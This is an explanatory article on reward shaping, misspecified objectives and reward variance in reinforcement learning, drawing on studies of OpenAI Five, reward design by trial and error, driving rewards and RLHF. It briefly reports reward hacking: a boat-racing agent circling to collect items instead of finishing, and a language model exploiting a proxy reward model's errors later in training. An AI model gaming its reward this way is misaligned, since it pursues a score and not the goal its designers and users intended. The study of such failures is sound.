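# Reward shaping and misspecified objectives: how steep reward gradients can train a policy toward the wrong target

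## Reward functions, shaping and two ways to miss a goal

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds extra rewards to those the task already gives, so that the program has some guidance before it first succeeds. Designers have used the technique for decades, in robotics and more recently in training language models. It often works, but it can also make the program very good at something nobody wanted. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how large the extra rewards are and how abruptly they change from one situation to the next.

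### Agents, returns and policy gradients

The agent is the learner, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as success, a crash or a time limit.

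Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, trained a controller to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. The state consists of five numbers: the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, the rates of change of both, and the angle to the goal. Each action sets the torque on the handlebars and how far the rider shifts sideways. A lean of more than 12 degrees counts as a fall and ends the episode.

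The same scheme covers language models, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and appending it to the current state gives the next state. The policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete response. The reward typically arrives once, at the end, as a mark for a correct final answer or as a score from a second model trained to judge responses.

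Learning algorithms aim at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Because the policy and the environment can both involve chance, the quantity to maximise is an average, the expected return of a policy π:

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹ (about 0.39) to the return. Nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues, so a correct answer earns the same return however long the response is. A lower value would favour short responses even without an explicit rule about length.

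Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to raise J when the policy is a neural network. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the returns. It then changes the network's parameters slightly, so that actions followed by high returns become more probable and actions followed by low returns less so, and repeats the process with the new policy. On average, the change follows the policy gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Raw returns are noisy, so many versions subtract an estimate of the return the current policy would get anyway. Actions then become more probable when this difference, called the advantage, is positive and less probable when it is negative.

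The procedure is local. It updates the policy in small steps, using behaviour that the current policy produces, so a much better policy far from the current one does not affect the updates.

### When success never turns up

An agent starts in cell 0, at the left end of a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to n. Each action moves it one cell left or right, except that a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell n gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives no reward. The intended behaviour is to walk right, which takes n steps and yields a return of γⁿ⁻¹. The task is simple enough that anyone can work out by hand how an extra reward affects it.

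The corridor has a sparse reward, which is given only at rare events such as success. A dense reward is given at most steps. The problem with sparse rewards is clearest at the start of training. Suppose that n is 20, that a new policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each step, and that training ends every episode after 20 steps. An episode then succeeds only if every step is to the right, which happens about once in a million episodes. In a batch of a thousand episodes, every return will almost certainly be zero. In that case every advantage is zero, and so is the update. The true policy gradient is not zero, because success has some probability, but the algorithm estimates it from sampled episodes, which all have the same return.

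The corridor is a mild case. Without the cut-off, a coin-flipping agent reaches the goal after n(n + 1) steps on average, or 420 when n is 20, and learning can begin. Tasks in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt are much harder. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution to a reasoning problem falls exponentially with the length of the chain. If each step has an independent 80% chance of being correct, a fifty-step derivation is correct about once in 70,000 attempts. Martin makes a similar point about complex control problems, where a random initial policy may have a vanishingly small probability of ever reaching the goal.

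Sparse rewards are easy to specify and leave the agent free to find solutions that the designer had not thought of. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which they attribute to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. They also consider sparse rewards harder to exploit. However, a reward that checks only the final answer can reinforce correct answers reached for the wrong reasons.

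### Shaping, from dogs to language models

Animal trainers faced the problem first. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the name "shaping" to rewarding rough approximations of a behaviour and then gradually demanding closer ones. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers from a closet. An owner who rewards only the complete fetch may wait for ever, so the owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

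"Shaping" has a slightly different meaning in reinforcement learning. An animal trainer keeps changing what earns the reward, but Parr doubts that constant adjustment is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms. The formal version in the lecture instead adds a shaping term F to the task reward R and trains the agent on the sum, R + F. In the corridor, F might give a small reward for every step to the right. For language models, Yang and colleagues list shaping terms that reward a suitable response length, the required format, a style, readable grammar, or progress from one step of a solution to the next.

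The bicycle task illustrates how a suitable shaping term can help a controller learn. Martin used a reward that fell as the bicycle leaned further and as it pointed further away from the goal, so the controller got feedback throughout the ride. The controller fell over between 40 and 60 times before it could stay upright for a whole episode. After one such episode, it consistently rode straight to the goal in close to the minimum time. Shaping was only partly responsible for this fast learning, because the learning method also built a model of the bicycle's motion as it went along.

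A dense reward also requires more of its designer, who has to judge the value of intermediate states and steps, and mistakes in those judgments can do serious damage. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that were not potential-based. A potential-based reward is the discounted change in a number assigned to each state.

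### The reward on paper and the reward in mind

A misspecified objective involves a gap between two reward functions. The true reward would express exactly what the designer wants, but usually nobody has it in a form that a computer can evaluate. The agent instead trains on a proxy reward, which is the function the designer actually wrote, including any shaping terms.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) gives the example of a reward function for landing a helicopter with its engine off, an emergency manoeuvre that human pilots practise. A crash earns −1,000, and a safe landing earns a positive reward that depends on how smooth it was. The designer still has to decide how much a bump matters relative to missing the landing spot or giving passengers a rough ride. Pilots have a good sense of these trade-offs but probably could not put numbers on them. The designer has to choose numbers,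 which may be wrong even though each factor is sensible to include in the reward.

### A misspecified reward or a stuck learner

Suppose the helicopter lands badly after training. One possible explanation is that the designer misspecified the reward, so that a bad landing scores at least as well on the proxy as a good one. In that case, a more powerful learning algorithm would only produce bad landings more reliably. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which an agent earned rewards both for collecting items and for winning the race. The agent circled in a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and did not complete the race.

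The other explanation is that the reward is fine but the search has failed. Good landings score highest, but the learner is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. Policy-gradient methods are prone to this because they compare a policy only with similar ones.

The two failures can look identical on video. A stuck learner needs more exploration or a better algorithm, but neither would fix a misspecified reward. Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a way to tell the failures apart, which the 2018 draft calls the Optimization Verification test. The test compares the proxy reward of the human pilot's landing with that of the learned landing. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm is at fault for not finding something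 as good. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault. (The slides state the test for a cost to be minimised, so the inequalities there run the other way.) The pilot need not be perfect, because, as Ng notes, any behaviour better than the learned one will do.

A small change to the corridor produces both verdicts. Suppose n is 10, γ is 0.9, and the left wall has a door, so that a step left from cell 0 now pays 0.1 and ends the episode. Walking right earns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and remains the best behaviour. But a policy that always leaves by the door is a local optimum. If that policy is altered slightly so that it occasionally steps right, it nearly always comes straight back and collects the same 0.1 two steps later, discounted to 0.081. Reaching the goal would take ten of these rare steps in a row, which almost never happens.

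Training at first pushes even an untrained policy that picks each action with equal probability towards the door, because under that policy a step right from cell 0 is worth only about 0.05, while leaving is worth 0.1. Training may still recover if the agent learns to go right in later cells before it stops visiting them.

If an agent has settled on the door when the walk scores 0.39 and the door 0.1, then by this test the learner is stuck. If we raise the door's reward to 0.5 and train again, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the door now outscores the walk, so the reward is at fault.

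The comparison has to use the whole proxy, including shaping terms and discounting. On the original task reward alone, the walk scores higher than the door in both versions of the corridor, so an engineer who used only that reward would blame the learner each time. If the same policy can earn quite different returns from one episode to the next, the engineer should compare averages, because a single pair of episodes proves little. The engineer should also check the environment. In the helicopter slides, Ng first looks for a controller that flies well in simulation and badly in the air, because in that case the fault is in the simulator.

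The test also requires someone to supply the better behaviour. For a landing, they can copy a pilot, but for an unsolved mathematical problem there may be no intended solution to score, in which case the test is impossible.

Even if the test shows that the learner is at fault, the reward may still be misspecified. The test shows only that the proxy ranks the intended behaviour above the learned one. A third behaviour, which the agent has not yet found, may outscore both. If engineers then improve the search, the agent can escape its local optimum but go past the intended behaviour to an exploit. It therefore seems wise to repeat the test after every substantial improvement in training.

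Steep rewards can produce either failure. Steepness has several exact definitions, but the door's reward is steep in the ordinary sense, because a single step from the start can take the learner from no reward to an immediate one. A door reward of 0.1 can trap a learner even though walking right is still the best policy. If the reward is above 0.39, leaving becomes the best policy.

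## How designers choose a reward that guides learning

The corridor has so few rewards that its designer can compare them by hand. In a larger task, the designer has to decide which quantities earn a reward, how much each counts relative to success, and how the reward rises as the agent makes progress. There is no standard procedure for making these choices, and most designers adjust the numbers until the agent behaves well.

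### The reward behind OpenAI Five

The reward used to train OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is unusually well documented. Two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 time steps. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a policy that wins as often as possible, but trained it on a reward with 21 components. They chose these at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Some of the weights were as follows:

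| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Whole team |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

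The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy only reduces a total that would otherwise be very high, because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have rewards of their own. A weight is therefore hard to interpret without the others that apply to the same event.

A barracks and 1,000 gold also each start with a higher reward (6) than a win (5), but every reward except the one for winning or losing is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.1, so a barracks earns about 0.6, while a win still earns 5. Berner and colleagues introduced the decay because heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on. Without it, the late game would produce most of the reward and the learner would neglect the opening.

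Payment can also rise with progress in different ways. For a building, two thirds of the reward comes in proportion to the damage done and the last third arrives at once when the building falls. A third-tier tower thus pays 3 gradually and 1.5 as a lump sum. For a hero whose health is a fraction x of the maximum, the value of that health is

x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴

The health reward rises from 0 at death to 2 at full health, and it rises much more steeply when health is low. The first 10% of health adds about 0.44, while the last 10% adds about 0.10. Berner and colleagues set this curve once and never tuned it.

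As training progressed, Berner and colleagues increased how much heroes shared their rewards, using a setting called team spirit, τ. Each hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. The goal was τ = 1, since only the team can win. But rewarding a hero for its teammates' actions gives it a noisy signal about its own, so τ started lower.

They also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the result of the game. To their surprise, it still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for that program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped reward and seemed weaker in the opening. The agent without shaping also had a much longer planning horizon (an hour instead of three minutes), so the comparison doesn't isolate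 the effect of shaping. The experiment was also too small to show whether shaping raised or lowered the skill that full-scale training could reach.

### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Two standard textbooks advise against this kind of design. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". On a strict reading, every departure from the true reward is an error, including most of the weights above.

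There is a good argument against the strict reading. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out an early version, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it with further experiments. They separate the reward r that an agent learns from and the measure F by which the designer judges its whole lifetime. (They call F "fitness", by analogy with evolution.) For a given agent A and a range of environments E, the optimal reward is the one whose use leads to the highest F on average:

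r* = argmax over r of E[ F(lifetime of A learning from r) ]

The average covers both the environments and chance events. One candidate for r is F itself, given to the agent as it accumulates, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well as F. The interesting question is whether another reward can do strictly better.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the open box then has a 10% chance of closing at each step. F is the number of meals the agent eats. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, all based only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version of the experiment, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did in that time could raise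 F.

The best reward based only on meals gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. The best reward overall gave 0.5 or 0.3 after a meal, depending on the boxes. It gave a hungry agent −0.01 if a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box was slightly better than wandering about. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared. They also learned to run between the two boxes and eat from both, while agents rewarded only for meals mostly waited beside one box until it closed. In the version with food from the start, the best reward again favoured opening boxes and led to more meals.

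Under some of the other candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

A reward can thus guide an agent or judge it, and the strict advice is right about judging. A designer who ranked agents by how many boxes they opened would choose some of the worst eaters. The best reward for guiding an agent depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) say in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer benefits from giving an agent different goals from the designer's own when the agent is limited in its ability to achieve them. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* lists computation, representation and data among these limits. An agent without such limits would maximise F when given F as its reward, so no other reward could improve on F.

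This defence of shaping is narrow. A reward that suits one learner over 20,000 steps may hold back a better learner, or the same learner over a longer life. The designer also needs to be able to compute F to compare the candidates. This is easy when F counts meals, but if F is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, the search will find the reward that scores best on that proxy. Trying tens of thousands of rewards is also feasible only on a small grid.

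### Trial and error

In practice, designers search far less systematically. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches it, changes the reward and starts again. Booth and colleagues wanted to know whether rewards designed this way suit the task, or only the algorithm the designer was using.

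Another experiment also used a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The true measure of the agent's success is how many of its 200 steps it spends not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

In the first part of the study, which involved no people, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the true measure. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings would be similar if a reward's quality did not depend on the algorithm. The correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate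 changed. A comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards produced correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training with the lower discount factor, but about 13,000 with the higher one.

These correlations are very low, but learning does not explain all of the effect. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward. The true measure also covers all of training, so it favours rewards that speed up learning as well as those that lead to the right behaviour.

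In the second part, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 rewards on average. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure. The intended policy was the best one under 83% of the final rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

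Most participants made the mistake of ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a number to match. The agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, and a sensible ranking can produce sums that favour the wrong behaviour. One participant chose −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. By a rough estimate that ignores discounting, an agent that stays at the water and drinks when thirsty earns about 0.45 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth to eat earns about 0.62, so the agent eats. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes back and forth spends most of its time walking and often has to turn back thirsty, so its average falls to about 0.39. The best policy is then to stay at the water and never eat. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

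Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants whose final reward was valid in the easy layout had overfitted it, as in the first part. This figure is less convincing because it includes anyone who had tried a reward that did clearly better than the final one on at least one of three standard algorithms, and participants may not have used any of those algorithms with the same settings. Even someone who chose well might be counted as overfitting. Still, some gaps were enormous. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the standard algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

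### Checking a driving reward by hand

The grid is a laboratory task, but Knox and colleagues found similar problems in published research on self-driving cars. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, such as rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. The behaviour these rules encourage usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues tried to establish the exact reward in ten of the papers and usually had to ask the authors, because only one paper described the whole problem thoroughly. All eight groups that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

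Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, some of which require only arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for each kilometre of progress and subtracts C points for a collision, and the trip is 10 km long. A car that stays parked scores 0, one that arrives safely scores 10, and one that crashes halfway scores 5 − C. If C is 3, the crash scores 2, which is more than staying parked. Almost everyone would consider that ordering wrong, yet Knox and colleagues found it in seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation.

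A larger penalty fixes the ordering but leaves the question of how much risk the reward tolerates. If C is 20, the crash earns −15. Let p be the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked score the same when

10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.6. That is one and a half safe trips for every crash. Counting the 5 km driven before the crash, the car covers 20 km per collision. A car that crashes every 25 km would therefore score better under this reward than one that never leaves the garage.

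Knox and colleagues compared these break-even distances with accident statistics. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still have been preferable to not driving. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards of safety do not apply.)

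The obvious remedy is a very large penalty, but an untrained policy crashes constantly, so a penalty large enough to reflect real risk may teach it to stay parked, a local optimum of the kind described for the corridor. Knox and colleagues partly accept this objection. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. The true reward stays fixed, and only the training reward changes. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

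*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks, but criticises some of them as hard to carry out. In particular, nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving, and the crash calculation works because someone already knew to check for crashes.

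### Treating the written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different response, inverse reward design. The designer still writes a reward, but the system treats it as evidence of what the designer wants and uses it to estimate the true reward. Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach, because many of their participants' rewards were valid in some layouts but not in others.

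The reward that led to staying at the water is an example. An agent that maximizes it in the opposite-corners layout never eats. But if the designer had only the adjacent-corners layout in mind, the reward is evidence that they wanted the agent to eat as often as thirst allows, because that is the behaviour it produces there. Many other rewards produce the same behaviour in that layout, including a simple reward for not being hungry, and some of them would lead the agent to the food in the opposite-corners layout. An agent that considered all of these rewards would at least have reason to doubt that it should take the original one literally.

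The main weakness is that the inference depends on an assumption about how people write rewards. A system that assumes the written reward works well in the layout the designer had in mind will draw the wrong conclusion when it doesn't. In the study, 17% of the final rewards failed even in the easy layout. One of them made it best to keep drinking indefinitely, and a system that trusted this reward would wrongly infer that the designer valued drinking for its own sake. Booth and colleagues suggest that future methods should model people's systematic errors, such as ranking conditions without considering how rewards add up. Even with a correct model of the designer, several true rewards may fit the evidence equally well, so the agent still needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty.

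### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2024, language models have taken over some of the trial and error in reward design. In early systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, and later ones such as REvolve and R* in 2025, a language model writes or refines a reward function as program code. These systems usually generate several candidates, evaluate them and train on the one that does best. Training for language models themselves has moved in a similar direction. Yang and colleagues describe methods in which one language model judges another's answers directly. They also describe a more recent proposal to extract scoring rules from one model and have another check whether answers satisfy them.

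Designers must still choose among the candidate rewards they generate, and Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *RHYVE* that the best candidate can change during training. A reward that closely matches the task may be too sparse or too sharp to learn from early in training, and a reward that helps early on may later lead the learner away from the task. Their method saves a copy of the learner at several points in training. It then trains each copy briefly on each candidate reward separately and compares the resulting policies on a common measure such as success rate. If one candidate performs best throughout, training uses only that reward. If a second candidate reliably overtakes the first, training switches to it. If the results are unclear, the method makes no switch.

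Wu and colleagues tested this mainly on a simulated robot-arm task with sparse success. Early in training, comparisons between rewards were unstable or favoured a dense reward suited to early learning. One reward won consistently only after the policy had become more competent. With three hand-designed candidates and eight runs per method, training from the start on the reward closest to the task gave an average peak success of 0.215 and a final success of 0.022. A short warm-up on the dense reward raised these to 0.389 and 0.163. Doubling the warm-up erased most of the gain in peak success and reduced final success to 0.089.

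With rewards generated by language models, the benefit varied a great deal. The same short warm-up raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another, so Wu and colleagues do not recommend a fixed schedule. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because there were few runs, results varied widely between them, and a high peak can collapse by the end of training. The method also relies on an already specified measure of success. It can help designers decide which generated reward to use and when, but the comparison will miss anything they care about that the measure omits.

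## Three meanings of a steep reward gradient

People who call a reward steep or sharp may mean that the reward changes a lot between similar situations, that a small change to the current policy would raise its expected return a lot, or that a trained policy would lose a lot of return if its parameters shifted slightly. A training run can have any one of these properties without the other two, so it helps to give them separate names and formulas.

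### Slope, gradient size and sharpness

Reward slope compares neighbouring states, or similar outputs of a language model. If y and y′ are neighbours and success pays R, then

slope(y, y′) = |r(y) − r(y′)| / R

The slope depends only on the reward function, so it doesn't change when the policy does. In the corridor with a door at the left end, leaving by the door gave a reward of 0.1 and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, so the slope at the door was 0.1.

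Gradient size depends on the policy as well. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and J(θ) for its expected return, the gradient size is the length of the policy gradient:

‖∇J(θ)‖

It measures how fast expected return rises when the parameters move in the best direction, and it changes throughout training.

Sharpness describes a policy that has already reached a local optimum θ*. One way to measure it is by the largest loss of return that a parameter change δ of length at most ε can cause:

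sharpness(θ*, ε) = J(θ*) − min J(θ* + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At a smooth optimum the gradient is zero, so sharpness there depends on how strongly J curves downwards on either side.

A reward can have a steep slope without being steep in the other two senses. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 if it stops within 10 cm of a target and 0 otherwise, and the policy's only parameter is the stopping point. Two stopping points on either side of the 10 cm mark differ in reward by 1, so the slope there is 1. But if the arm stops exactly on the target, the gradient is zero and the optimum is flat, because moving the stopping point by a few centimetres doesn't change the reward.

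The gradient can also be large when the slope is gentle. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a very long corridor and earns 0.01 for each step to the right, so the slope is only 0.01. A goal too far away to reach would give a reward of 1. If one parameter q sets the probability of stepping right at every step, the expected return without discounting is 100 × 0.01 × q = q. The gradient is therefore 1, as large as if a single choice decided whether the agent received the goal's whole reward. The optimum at q = 1 is not sharp, since lowering q by 0.01 reduces the expected return by only 0.01.

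An optimum can be sharp even when the reward has no steep slope. Suppose the arm's reward is 1 − (x/100)², where x is its distance from the target in centimetres, up to 100. Moving the stopping point by one centimetre never changes the reward by more than 0.02. But suppose the controller is very sensitive to its parameter θ, with x = 5,000θ. At θ = 0 the arm stops on the target and the gradient is zero, yet changing θ by 0.01 moves the arm 50 cm and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.75.

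This last case also shows that gradient size and sharpness depend on the units of the parameters. Rescaling θ would change both without changing what the arm does, so comparisons are safest between policies with the same architecture. Slope and gradient size determine the direction and speed of training. Sharpness matters mostly after training, where some researchers have linked it to reward hacking.

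### Multiplying every reward by a constant

If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive constant c, every return becomes c times as large, and so does the expected return of every policy:

J_c(π) = c · J(π)

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number keeps the policies in the same order, so the best policy stays the same. In the corridor, multiplying by 10 raises the value of walking to the goal from about 0.39 to 3.9 and that of leaving by the door from 0.1 to 1, so walking is still better. Raising only the door's reward to 0.5 makes leaving by the door the best policy. The target can change only if the relative sizes of the rewards change, which is why the definition of slope divides by the reward for success.

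The constant does affect training. It multiplies the gradient by c, so in the simplest algorithms it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c.

Language-model training often breaks the invariance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. The quantity to maximise usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

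J(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing λ by 10. Either change lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase its reward, even where the reward is wrong.

### How a softmax policy responds to rewards

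Language models choose among options with a softmax. Each option y has a number z(y), called its logit, and its probability is

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

where the sum runs over all options. In reality a language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, but the mathematics is simpler if each complete answer to a prompt has a logit of its own. The expected reward is then J = Σ π(y) r(y).

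Raising z(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces the probability of every other answer y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). The total effect on J is

∂J/∂z(y) = π(y)(1 − π(y)) r(y) − Σ π(y)π(y′) r(y′) = π(y) [r(y) − J]

where this sum leaves out y itself. The term in brackets is the advantage of y. Under gradient ascent, each logit therefore grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage.

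The logit of a rare answer thus grows slowly, however good the answer is. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) with probability 0.001, a mediocre one (reward 0.2) with probability 0.5, and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.101. The excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of about 0.0009, while the mediocre answer's grows at about 0.05, or 55 times as fast. This is one way training can stall on mediocre outputs.

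The rule also explains why designers want some slope. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The average is 0.5, so the better answer has an advantage of 0.01, and its logit gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. If the scores were 1 and 0, the advantage would be 0.5 and the gradient 0.25. The ranking is the same, but plain gradient ascent takes 50 times as long to reach any given preference for the better answer with the first pair of scores.

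### Reward variance and slow learning

A steep slope helps only if the current policy actually visits both sides of it. Reward variance takes this into account by measuring the spread of rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to give:

Var = E[(r(y) − J)²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

In the second form, y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, so large differences between answers it almost never gives contribute almost nothing.

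The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. With one logit per answer, the sizes of all the logit gradients add up to at most σ. In the example with two answers, the total equals σ, which is 0.01 when the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and 0.5 when they are 1 and 0.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for models that generate text token by token. For any prompt,

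‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 · L · K · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output and K measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The bound does not depend on the average reward. A prompt to which the model reliably gives bad answers can therefore produce as little gradient as one it has mastered. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve this problem. It rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts with little variance still count for very little beside the others.

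Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had a considerable number of prompts with low average rewards and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Controlled experiments showed that poor exploration was not the only explanation. Raising the learning rate, making the outputs more random and rewarding randomness were not enough. A short period of supervised training on example answers before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

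A small gradient at the start of training could in principle grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance limits this growth too, because the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts under the initial policy. The time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

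t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the increase, the output length, the KL penalty and the network. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long. The same bound applies to the true reward, even though training uses only the proxy.

The bound can be loose. In the two-answer example, changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.51 and 0.49 reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.0001. The bound's minimum time rises about 14-fold, while the actual time rises 50-fold. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the bound would weaken if the network became more sensitive to its parameters during training. Experiments were therefore needed to test whether variance matters in ordinary training.

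### Why a less accurate reward can teach faster

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that, for policies with one logit per answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

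Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers. One reward model ranks them all correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, so the policy hardly changes during training. Another gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and ranks the rest in the wrong order, with scores close to 0. Its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but it quickly makes the good answer more likely if the initial policy gives that answer with reasonable probability.

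To test this, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using several rewards normalised to a common scale. Evaluating with people would have been expensive, so they used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked every answer correctly but had lower variance.

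| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Proxy, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Proxy, no own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. This is not very surprising, because Razin and colleagues had multiplied its scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left almost no signal there. But for roughly the first pass through the training prompts, training on a proxy also raised the true reward more than training on the unaltered true reward did. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes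 fell, as the model began to exploit the proxy's errors.

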